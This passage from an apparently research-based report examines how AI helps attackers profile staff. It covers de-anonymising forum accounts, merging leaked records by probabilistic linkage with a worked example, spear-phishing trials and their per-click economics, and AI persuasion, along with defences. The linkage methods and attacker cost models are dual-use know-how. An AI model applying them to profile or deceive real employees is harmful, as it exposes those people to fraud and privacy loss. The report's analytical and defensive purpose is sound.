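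Four options form six pairs, and the average τ of 0.36 corresponds to ordering about four of them correctly, compared with three by guessing. The system did best on questions about communication (0.54) and worse on careers (0.30) and interests (0.23), so it was better at predicting how to approach someone than what to talk about. The researchers sent no deceptive messages, so the test does not show whether better predictions lead to more successful attacks.

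### Linking anonymous accounts to real people

Employees also write under pseudonyms. An IT administrator might ask on a forum for help with a faulty system and describe it more frankly than they would under their own name. An attacker who links that account to the administrator learns about both the person and the system.

Lermen and colleagues tested this first with an AI agent that could search the web. Their sample was 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to summarise each user's posts, removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to the agent. It correctly named 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Among 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers in software, the agent named only nine, because many of their posts were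 too generic.

A second experiment is closer to what an attacker researching staff would do, because it started from a known person and looked for their anonymous account. The researchers searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A model summarised each account, and a similarity search picked the 100 closest candidates for each profile. One model then chose the best candidate or declined to choose, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave a confidence score. The researchers could increase precision by requiring a higher score for an answer, but this lowered recall.

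At 99% precision, the full method found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 4.4% for the similarity search alone. An older statistical method, which compared listed attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a model compare the candidates in detail. At 90% precision, the share of accounts found fell modestly, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and the authors extrapolate to about 45% with a million.

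How much people write matters more. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Everyone in the Hacker News tests had publicly linked their accounts, so they may have cared less about anonymity than most pseudonymous users. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower in practice, but argue that the rate of false matches should be similar.

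Precision also depends on how many of the people an attacker looks up have an account to find. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

Here π is the share of candidates who have an account. TPR is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without an account whom the system matches to one anyway. Suppose that TPR is 50% and both error rates are 2%. If everyone has an account, 96% of the matches are right. That figure falls to 71% if one person in ten has an account, and to 20% if one in a hundred does. If only two of Aldery's 180 employees used the forum, an attacker who ran all 180 through such a system would get mostly false matches. The attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues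 found that their method could still reach 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it then found only about 9% of the accounts that existed.

Newer models are good at rating their confidence in their own answers. Wen and Li wrote 822 fictional interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. When the researchers kept only answers that the model had marked as high-confidence, precision in the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. Without web search, three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people using only what they had learned in training.

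Real interviews were much harder to match to people. Wen and Li examined 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals that Anthropic had published, and found 43 verifiable matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has the right answers and the direct attempts used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the fictional interviews drew on people with public web pages about their work, and most employees are less visible.

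Mistakes in researching staff can affect bystanders. When the right name was in the search results but a model didn't choose it, the model named another specific person 82% of the time.

Identifying people also takes less skill than it used to. A 2008 study used purpose-built software to link anonymous Netflix ratings to individuals. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 reproduced the attack from plain-language instructions, using two to eight imprecise film ratings per person.

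### Mapping the organisation

Even an accurate profile of an employee leaves out much of what an attacker needs. It might show that she handles supplier payments, but not whether she can change bank details alone, who approves large invoices, or which member of the help desk resets accounts.

Researchers were mapping companies from public data long before language models. *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (2013) reconstructed who knew whom at several firms from what employees had exposed on Facebook, LinkedIn and elsewhere. People in leadership roles stood out by their position in the network, and clusters of contacts gave clues to the firm's structure. *Organizational Chart Inference* (Zhang, Yu and Lv, 2015) inferred who reported to whom, but from a company's internal social network, which an outsider can't normally see.

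Neither result identifies the people who matter most in a payment fraud. A finance director is easy to find, but the person who enters the new bank details may be a junior clerk with few connections. A chart of managers and subordinates doesn't show who has permission to do what.

Language models could plausibly do better, because they can read job adverts and descriptions of duties as well as lists of contacts. However, none of these studies gave a model a company's name, asked it who approves payments and who resets accounts, and checked the answers against the company's records. Casoria and Romano's ratings of organisational access come closest, but they cover one person at a time and rely on that person's opinion. Attackers evidently find such research worthwhile. The same paper lists eight documented campaigns that used social media, and in five of them the attackers worked out who held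 which job. Two of these used voice phishing against IT staff and help desks. The list does not show how much of the work AI did or could do.

Cheap profiling may make a precise map less necessary. Casoria and Romano's system cost about 16 cents a person in model fees, so profiling all 180 Aldery employees would cost about $29. The attacker could research everyone before choosing whom to target, which would ease the selection problem that Herley described.

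Attackers could also learn the rest from inside the organisation. In *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026), an ethical hacker known as Freaky Clown describes attackers who research 50 people in an organisation, send convincing emails to junior staff and work upwards from there. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the gap in the research. Once attackers can read one finance clerk's mailbox, they can see from old approval requests who signs off payments.

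## How leaked personal data is merged into profiles

Joan Petrie's page on a professional network shows that she handles supplier payments, but not her date of birth, home address, mobile number or passwords. Criminals get such details by breaking into the companies that hold them, or by infecting the computers people type them on. An attacker who combines the stolen records with Joan's public profile has more material for a pretext, and may be able to pose as Joan.

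### The supply of stolen data

In *Stayin' Alive*, Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,521 Telegram channels that offered stolen data or directed people to it. Between August 2024 and August 2025 they gathered about 14 million messages and logged 3.6 million shared files. They then sampled each channel's messages week by week and used a language model to label the kinds of data on offer.

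| Type of data | What it contains | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Usernames and passwords, sometimes with the site they open | 22% |
| Infostealer logs | Passwords plus cookies, browsing history, saved form entries and details of the computer | 21% |
| Payment cards | Card details and access to online banking | 19% |
| Breached databases | Files stolen from companies, governments and schools, including trade secrets | 18% |
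| Personal information | Names, addresses, phone numbers, jobs, interests, medical history | 14% |
| Personal documents | Scans of passports and driving licences, selfies | 4% |

The shares measure how often each type appeared in the weekly samples, not how many people the data covers. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not analyse the stolen data, and they could not tell how much was genuine. They also could not see most closed or paid channels.

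Sellers often named files of personal information after the kind of people in them, such as employees, students, investors or the rich. Marjanov and colleagues take this as a sign that buyers use the files for targeted phishing. The names of database files most often referred to businesses. Channels that sell credentials and infostealer logs usually charge a subscription of about $120 to $250 a month. That is several times what it would cost to profile all of Aldery's staff from public pages, but far less than a $40,000 invoice.

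An infostealer is a malicious program that copies the passwords people enter on an infected computer, along with other browser data. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, describes in *Inside the Synthient Threat Data* a collection that an American college student gathered from Telegram, forums and other sources. Its infostealer logs contained 183 million different email addresses. Each entry consisted mainly of a website address, an email address and the password for that site.

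Hunt's service already had 91% of the addresses on record from earlier leaks, because criminals keep reposting the same logs. The other 16.4 million had not appeared in any breach it had recorded.

Three fields can reveal a good deal about a person. When Hunt asked some of the people in the logs to check their entries, one man confirmed that he had used the listed casinos, cryptocurrency sites and privacy services. Two more of his email addresses were in the collection with the same set of passwords, which shows that reused passwords can link accounts even if they share no name or address. The sites' country endings also hinted at where he lived, and another person's list consisted largely of Greek websites.

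### How records are joined

The simplest way to merge two files is an exact join, which links records that share an identifier, such as an email address or a customer number. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, exact joins rarely link two different people, but they tend to miss true matches because one typing error or blank field can prevent a link.

Names are especially unreliable for matching records. In *Probabilistic record linkage*, Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015) use first and last names to join two files that list the same four people, and only one person matches. The other three fail to match because of differences in capitals, hyphens, nicknames and spelling. A program can remove many of these differences by putting every name in the same case and deleting punctuation. It can also score how similar two names are. Turning "Steele" into "Steel"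 takes one deletion in a six-letter name, so their similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Probabilistic record linkage adds up the evidence from several fields, none of which has to be unique. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard version in 1969. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-linkage software, explains that it gives each field two probabilities:

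- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors.
- u is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people.

If the field agrees, its match weight is

log2(m / u)

and if it disagrees, the weight is

log2[(1 − m) / (1 − u)]

which is normally negative. Each additional point doubles the odds that the records describe the same person. Agreement on sex is worth less than one point, because about half of all strangers share it. A rare surname is worth more than a common one. In an example by Sayers and colleagues, each of two files lists the same ten people, seven named Smith and three named Sayers. Agreement on "Smith" is about 1.7 times as likely for a true match as for a false one, while agreement on "Sayers" is five times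 as likely.

The calculation also needs a starting weight, log2[λ / (1 − λ)], where λ is the probability that two records match before anyone compares their fields. This is usually strongly negative, since nearly all the records in a large file belong to other people. If W is the starting weight plus all the field weights, the probability of a match is

2^W / (1 + 2^W)

### Three records and a false match

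Suppose an attacker finds an old hotel record that names Aldery Pumps as Joan Petrie's employer, and wants her current mobile number. Two other leaked files each contain a J. Petrie.

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hotel loyalty scheme | Phone shop | Gym |
| Name | Joan Petrie | J. Petrie | J. Petrie |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1981 | 14 March 1981 | 14 March 1981 |
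| Sex | Female | Female | Female |
| Postcode | Family home | City flat | Family home |
| Email | Work address | Private address | None |
| Useful detail | Employer | Mobile number | Mobile number |

An exact join on email addresses links none of the records. In fact, record B is Joan's, from after she moved to the city, and record C belongs to her twin sister Jean, who still lives in the family home.

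The m and u values below for date of birth, sex and postcode come from *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017), a study that linked English hospital records. The values for surname and initial are invented. The attacker assumes that Joan appears once in each file of a million people, which gives a starting weight of −19.9.

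| Field | m | u | Weight, A with B | Weight, A with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname Petrie | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Initial J | 0.95 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.032 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.083 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sex | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | −1.6 | 16.1 |
| Starting weight | | | −19.9 | −19.9 |
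| Total | | | 6.0 | 23.7 |

The true match gets a probability of about 98%, but the false match scores higher, with odds of more than ten million to one in its favour. An attacker who trusted the higher score would add Jean's mobile number to Joan's profile and call Jean instead of her sister. If Joan's surname were Smith, and one person in a hundred shared it, the probability of the true match would fall to about 76%.

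The error arises because the model counts each matching field as independent evidence. Twins share a birth date, a surname and often an address because they were born together into the same family, so the second and third matches add much less evidence than the formula gives them. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues had the same problem with hospital records. For their most reliable set of links, they did not join records with different health-service numbers if there was any sign of a multiple birth.

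The user also has to set the minimum score for accepting a link, with the same trade-off between missed and false matches as in linking anonymous accounts. Attackers would probably choose different thresholds for different purposes, because someone sending thousands of emails can tolerate many wrong links, whereas someone preparing a single call to a help desk has more to lose from one wrong answer.

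None of this requires AI. Britain's Ministry of Justice routinely links people's prison, probation and court records in this way, as its *Splink Master Record* describes. Comparing every record in two files of a million records each would mean checking a trillion pairs, so programs usually compare only records that already agree on something, such as the year of birth. Good data matter more than sophisticated software. The exact rules used to link English hospital records missed 8.6% of true matches between 1998 and 2003, but only 0.4% between 2010 and 2015, when fewer records lacked a health-service number.

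### What language models may add

Record-linkage software needs each field in its own column, but many leaks aren't organised that way. A stolen archive may contain scanned contracts, emails, chat messages and support requests in several languages. Somebody must find the names and dates in this material before the software can compare them.

Marjanov and colleagues used a model to label their Telegram messages, and their results provide some evidence that models can handle such a mixture. They ran Gemma 3, which anyone can download, on their own servers so that no stolen data went to an outside company. To check the model's labels, two people independently labelled 90 samples. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the average overlap between labels was 0.89 for the two people alone and 0.77 with the model included. The model did equally well in English and other languages. However,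 it only had to assign messages to broad categories, which is much easier than reading a birth date from a poor scan or deciding which of two J. Petries wrote an email.

Attackers can also use a model to pick out the facts that matter. A linkage program can establish that a gym membership and an email about supplier accounts both belong to Joan, but it can't identify which one would help to redirect a payment. Anthropic (2025) reported an early attempt at this kind of sorting in August 2025. A member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum had connected Claude to infostealer logs. The system sorted websites into categories such as social media and gaming, ranked them by how often each victim visited them, and built a profile of the victim's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that this could help criminals decide which victims to pursue. The member was showing the system off to other forum users,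 so the case is better evidence of interest than of successful attacks.

In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a more developed operation against Uyghurs in Syria, which it attributes, with low confidence, to a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator, who knew no Arabic, extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator then used Claude to turn them into structured records in Chinese, match identities across platforms, and pick out people who might be open to recruitment because of money troubles or separation from their families. An attacker could use a company's leaked messages in a similar way, for example to find out who approves payments and who is new to the job.

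A disadvantage of models is that they may produce a plausible explanation for wrongly matching two documents to the same person, whereas the Fellegi-Sunter calculation produces a score that a user can inspect and correct. A user can combine the two methods by having a model extract the fields and conventional software compare them.

### Merged data in documented operations

Two French-speaking operators in the same Anthropic report built search services from breach data. One was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. This person ran a shop for stolen payment cards and merged several French breach datasets into a searchable service. One dataset held about 400,000 records from a telecoms or internet provider, including bank account numbers. The shop sold card records together with the cardholders' personal details and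 a map of their addresses.

The other operator was a hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist used Claude to help build a search engine containing tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The software converted identity and phone numbers to a standard format, cross-referenced leaks with data the operator had stolen, and ranked the results. Anyone who reached the service could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

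These steps are ordinary record linkage. AI mainly helped write the software, which allowed one person to build and run the entire platform. This probably matters more than any special ability to match people, because one person can now use methods that used to require a small team of programmers. Governments can also use AI to build such systems. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform that covered about 25 million SIM cards and could match phone users against the national biometric registry.

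The Russian espionage group that used hotel data to choose its targets had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. It was looking for people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A group linked to Iran, by contrast, started with a list of targets and automatically added facts from open sources about hundreds of people.

Leaked data can also do serious damage without being merged. Hunt writes that Uber's 2017 breach was attributed to employee passwords from earlier leaks. Five years later, intruders again got in with leaked credentials and then sent an employee repeated sign-in prompts. The later attack used social engineering but needed no detailed profile or AI.

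None of these cases shows how much the merged data helped the attackers. To measure that, researchers would have to make the same request to two comparable groups of employees, using only public facts with one group and adding leaked facts with the other. Using stolen data on people who had not agreed to it would be hard to justify, but volunteers could supply their own leaked data. Richer profiles did not raise click rates in the email testing described in the next section, but a leaked birth date is more useful in a call to the help desk than in an email.

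### Why personal facts fail as proof of identity

Many organisations identify callers by asking for personal facts, such as a date of birth, a postcode or the name of a manager. This check works only if nobody but the real person knows all the answers. Joan has given her birth date to a hotel and a phone shop and her postcode to every company that delivers to her, and her manager's name may be on Aldery's website. A profile that merges data from these sources can contain all the answers, even though each organisation holds only some of them.

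Suppose Aldery's help desk asks three questions, and the answer to each has leaked for half of the staff. If the leaks are unrelated, an attacker with access to all of them can answer all three questions for one employee in eight, or about 22 of the 180. Merging the records shows the attacker which employees these are. A fourth question of the same kind would reduce the number to about 11, but more genuine employees would fail because they had forgotten an answer or given a different one when they joined.

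Errors in the profile offer some protection. If the attacker had merged Jean's gym record with Joan's, the call to the help desk might fail because the postcode was wrong. But an employee who has moved house may also get an answer wrong, so help desk staff are likely to forgive a mistake. A help desk that relies on attackers having poor data will become less secure as the data improve.

A photograph of an identity document is not a reliable replacement. Discussions in the Telegram channels suggested that buyers wanted scans and selfies to pass "know your customer" checks, which banks and other financial firms use to verify customers' identities. Anthropic also describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that sent people to fake verification sites. The victims completed a genuine identity check, which the fake site relayed to the real one, while the group captured their documents and the verified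 session.

Personal facts are also harder to replace than passwords, and some, such as a date of birth, can't be changed at all. One person Hunt contacted confirmed that the password in the logs had been correct for his Gmail account a few months earlier, but he could make the stolen copy useless by changing it.

### Reducing what attackers can merge

Organisations can reduce the supply of leaked personal data by collecting less. A hotel that never asks for a birth date can't leak one, and its records are also harder to link to others. In the worked example, removing the date of birth from Joan's hotel record would lower its match score with the phone shop's record by 12.6 points, and the probability of a match from about 98% to 1%. The benefit depends on which fields remain. The family's postcode would still link the hotel record to Jean's, and a shared email address or phone number could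 reconnect Joan's two records immediately.

Data brokers, which legally collect and sell personal details, have often already linked a person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives, so an attacker does not have to. Deleting an employee's entry removes that source but does not affect copies that others have bought or stolen, and the broker may collect the same details again from public records. An employer would therefore have to repeat deletions regularly, and would probably benefit most by starting with finance staff, executives and the people who reset accounts.

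Online platforms can disrupt the trade. Telegram announced in September 2024 that it would cooperate more with law enforcement, and Marjanov and colleagues found that channels then faced a significantly higher risk of disappearing. By the end of the study, 79% of those that had offered stolen data were inactive. But many operators keep a separate channel that only links to the current one, so members can find the replacement after a ban. Channels with such a link gained an average of 25 members a day, compared with nine for the rest. The researchers suggest that Telegram focus on the channels that hold the links.

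These measures do nothing about data that criminals have already copied many times, and collecting less data doesn't stop an infostealer on an employee's home computer. A company can find some of the exposed accounts through Have I Been Pwned, which lets the verified owner of a domain search infostealer logs for that domain's email addresses. Aldery could then change the affected passwords, end any open sessions and clean the infected machines. Using a different password for every account would also stop attackers from linking accounts through repeated passwords.

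Aldery has the most control over what its own help desk accepts. The help desk can use birth dates, postcodes and employee numbers only to find the right account, and require an out-of-band check before anyone resets it. An attacker could still use stolen details to decide whom to impersonate, but those details would not be enough to take over the account.

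## What experiments show about success and cost

Researchers test AI-written phishing by sending people harmless emails and counting how many open the link. To measure how much AI helps an attacker, they need to compare the results with those for generic phishing, which shows how much the tailoring adds, and for emails that a person has researched and written, which shows whether AI improves on what an attacker could already do by hand. Two experiments published in 2026 include both comparisons. The click rate for fully automated spear phishing was 54% in one and 10% in the other.

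### A trial with 101 volunteers

For *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on university campuses and emails to university groups, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

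| Group | What they received | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A toned-down version of real spam that mentioned a seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | An invitation, apparently from a respected academic, to join a research project with few places and a deadline | 54% |
| Fully automated | An email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a profile that GPT-4o had compiled by searching the web | 54% |
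| AI with human help | The same, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending | 56% |

All three kinds of tailored email clearly drew more clicks than the generic one. The trial is much weaker evidence that AI matches human experts, because the groups were small. One person's decision moves a group's click rate by about four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%. The trial could therefore have missed a large gap between AI and experts in either direction.

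The expert emails were also a doubtful benchmark. They described a project broad enough to interest people in many fields, while the AI researched each person separately. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and those 11 had a click rate of 72%. That implies a rate of about 38% for the other 13, though the samples are too small to show that the error caused the difference.

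The researchers graded the AI's profiles themselves and rated 88% as correct and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field, which helped the tool find the right person even when the name was common. Human help added very little. The researchers corrected 8% of the profiles and changed the wording of 48% of the emails, usually by only a word or two.

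Afterwards, the researchers asked the volunteers why they had or hadn't clicked. About 40% of those in the two AI groups said the personal content made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the generic group. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

### A test on a university's staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory phishing training. A week before the first test email, the university told staff about the training and asked them to delete anything suspicious, but did not say when the emails would arrive.

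The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. They sent automated spear phishing emails to 3,310 of them, hand-written spear phishing emails to 100 and generic phishing emails to 600. The 3,731 employees without public information received only generic phishing emails.

For the automated emails, language models read up to five web pages about each person, wrote a profile, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. Most of these emails were about university matters, such as a conference or a possible collaboration. A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote the 100 manual emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Each generic email was either a password-reset message that the researchers adapted from earlier training or a survey invitation that GPT-4o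 wrote.

The hand-written spear phishing emails had a click rate of 24.2% (24 clicks from 99 delivered emails). The automated spear phishing emails had 330 clicks, or 10.0% of those sent and 10.4% of those delivered. The generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%.

Here the human did much better than the AI. Even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the hand-written emails, about 17%, is well above the automated result. However, one specialist wrote all 100 of these emails, so the figure may reflect that person's skill more than what a typical criminal could do in seven minutes.

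### Does tailoring triple the click rate?

In their abstract, Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI-written spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. That comparison overstates the effect of tailoring, because 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to staff without public information. Those staff, some of whom may rarely use their university address, clicked on 3.6% of generic emails, compared with 5.9% for colleagues with public information.

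A fairer comparison uses only staff with public information, whom the researchers divided into three groups according to the length of the AI-written profile.

| Staff group | Automated spear phishing | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium profile | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
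| Long profile | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
| All with public information | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| No public information | None sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Among comparable staff, automated spear phishing had 1.5 times the click rate of the AI-written generic email, 2.1 times that of the human-written one, and 1.8 times that of the two combined. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from the two combined (p ≈ 0.001), but it could explain the difference from the AI-written generic email alone (p ≈ 0.07).

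The paper's ratio of 2.74 matches a comparison of all spear phishing, including the successful hand-written emails, with all generic phishing. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives a ratio of 2.4 in its announcement.

Even the 1.8-fold increase may not be entirely due to tailoring, because the emails had different subjects. A conference invitation might attract more clicks than a password reset whether or not it mentions the recipient's work. In two earlier training exercises at the same university, generic emails had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so the choice of story alone can make a noticeable difference. The experiment supports an increase to between 1.5 and 2 times as many clicks, which is still a good return on a cost of three cents.

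### Why longer profiles did worse

Staff with long profiles clicked on automated spear phishing half as often as the others. Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the models paraphrasing and generalising when they had many facts, which made the emails vaguer. Models with few facts tended to copy them, so the emails stayed close to what the recipients did.

The researchers' measurements only partly support this. Profiles built from more material shared less vocabulary with their sources, but a typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. That difference is too small to explain a halved click rate.

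Another possibility is that people with a large public presence are more careful. The results for generic emails don't support this, since staff with long profiles and staff with short ones each produced 10 clicks from 183 emails. Ten clicks is a small number, though, and well-known academics may be used to ignoring conference invitations in particular.

Errors may also have contributed, since the models sometimes combined details about people with similar names, but the researchers did not measure how often.

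Francia and colleagues varied the amount of detail about the recipient in each email. Their 180 participants, all working adults in the United States, supplied their own job details, a colleague's first name and a short description of a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the participant's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth the colleague and project.

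Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the first level to about 36% at the second and third, and to 43.0% at the fourth. In the researchers' statistical model, each level raised the odds of choosing to click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) by 28%, which is a much smaller change than 28 percentage points. When the researchers compared the levels in pairs, only the difference between the first and fourth was clear.

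As the emails became more detailed, the share of participants who chose to report them also fell, from 37% to 28% of those who would not have clicked, while more simply deleted them. That means about 25 reports per 100 emails at the first level of detail and 16 at the fourth. If people behave this way at work, a well-tailored campaign would catch more employees and leave the security team with fewer warnings.

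A third of participants' comments about personal relevance were negative, and some described wrong details that had aroused suspicion. One participant's email was about lesson plans, which were not part of their job, and another's mentioned an events team that did not exist. Participants were also suspicious when a request came through the wrong channel, for example by email when colleagues would have used Microsoft Teams or the phone. An attacker would not learn from Joan Petrie's public page that Norrby Castings always phones before it changes anything.

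The two studies' findings can be reconciled. In Francia and colleagues' study, participants supplied accurate facts about their own work, and the instructions made the model use them. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the models had to find the facts and select the relevant ones. A correct and relevant detail seems to help, but a longer profile does not guarantee that the email will contain one.

Francia and colleagues asked people in a survey what they would do, and the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* measured how people perceived the emails, so neither study's results are comparable with click rates from real inboxes.

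### Why one trial found 54% and the other 10%

Differences between the participants, rather than AI, explain part of the gap between the two click experiments. The volunteers clicked on 12% of generic emails, about twice the 5.9% for emails to university staff that used public information. The volunteers had agreed to receive emails, and some were looking for the kind of opportunity on offer, including one who was applying for similar research programmes. The university staff had regular training and had just been warned, and they had not signed up to take part. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them.

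The remaining gap arises because tailoring multiplied the generic click rate by 4.7 among the volunteers but by only 1.8 among the staff. The models probably account for some of this difference, since Heiding and colleagues used two of the best commercial models of 2024. Their software started with each person's field and kept searching until it had enough material.

Czybik and colleagues ran much smaller models on their own hardware, partly to protect staff data and partly to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few people who had consented.

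Neither click rate applies directly to a company like Aldery. Its employees have not volunteered for marketing emails, so 54% looks too high, but they may not have had a recent warning either. Czybik and colleagues also cite a study in which generic AI-written emails had click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies. Ratios between groups in the same experiment are a better guide than the rates, because every group had similar recipients and the same amount of warning.

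### What a click costs

If each email costs c and a share p of recipients click, the average cost of a click is

c / p

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 automated emails, with $100 going to computing and $20 to web searches. Each email cost just under three cents. A hand-written email took seven minutes, which would cost $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
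|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | $0.03 | 10.4% | $0.29 |
| By hand | $3.50 | 24.2% | $14.46 |

Each click costs about 50 times less with automated emails, even though people clicked on hand-written ones more than twice as often. If Aldery's 180 employees behaved like the university's staff, sending automated emails to all of them would cost about $5 and produce 19 clicks. Writing the emails by hand would take 21 hours, cost $630 and produce 44 clicks.

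Writing to one person by hand costs $3.47 more than automating the email, but raises the chance of a click by about 14 percentage points. The extra expense is therefore worthwhile if a click from that person is worth more than about $25, as one from Joan might well be. With models like these, an attacker would do best to automate the emails to most of the staff and write by hand to the few whose clicks are worth more than that. The reason to write to anyone by hand disappears as models approach the quality of hand-written emails.

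The average also makes automation look slightly better than it is, because generic phishing costs almost nothing and gets some clicks too. For every 1,000 emails, tailoring cost $30 and produced about 45 more clicks than the generic emails sent to similar staff, so each extra click cost about 66 cents.

Heiding and colleagues' cost analysis goes beyond the click. In simplified form, their expected profit per email is

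m × p × q − w × t − C

Here m is the amount a successful attack brings in, p is the click rate and q is the chance that a click leads to payment. The attacker's costs depend on the hourly wage w, the time t per email and the fixed costs C. The researchers set m at $136, based on industry estimates. For automated emails, they assumed one minute of human time and fixed costs of five cents.

The weakest figure is q, because the researchers found no credible estimate for phishing. They instead used the share of visitors to commercial websites who buy something, which ranges from 0.6% to 7.9% by industry, with a median of 2.35%. At the median and an average global wage, an attacker makes a profit of about $1.63 per automated email. The researchers estimated that building the software would take 260 hours and cost $16,120, so an attacker would need 9,878 targets to break even. At the lowest value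 of q, the attacker would need 45,860.

These results depend heavily on the high click rate among the volunteers. If the rate were 10.4% instead of 54%, the profit per email would fall to about 24 cents and the break-even point would rise to roughly 66,000 targets. At American wages, each email would lose money. However, AI can now write much of the software, which would reduce the initial cost.

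The researchers' conclusion that AI always makes phishing more profitable needs more caution. Their model allows 15 minutes of labour for every generic email, as if the attacker wrote each one from scratch. Attackers send the same template to thousands of people, so generic phishing costs far less than the model assumes. The comparison with hand-written spear phishing is much sounder, because writing those emails does take time for each target.

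### Persuasion in conversation

If a target replies to an email, the attacker can answer questions and try another argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models persuade people in conversation. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, each with a human persuader, a persuasive AI, or an AI that talked about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

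In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours.

The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things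 up.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

These results make it plausible that an AI could keep a deceived employee talking and answer their doubts. Opinions drifted most of the way back within months, but that matters little to a fraudster who needs a payment the same day. The experiments involved no deception about who was asking. Participants had little reason to suspect fraud, risked no more than £1 and were paid to stay in the conversation, whereas an employee who feels uneasy can stop replying or ask a colleague.

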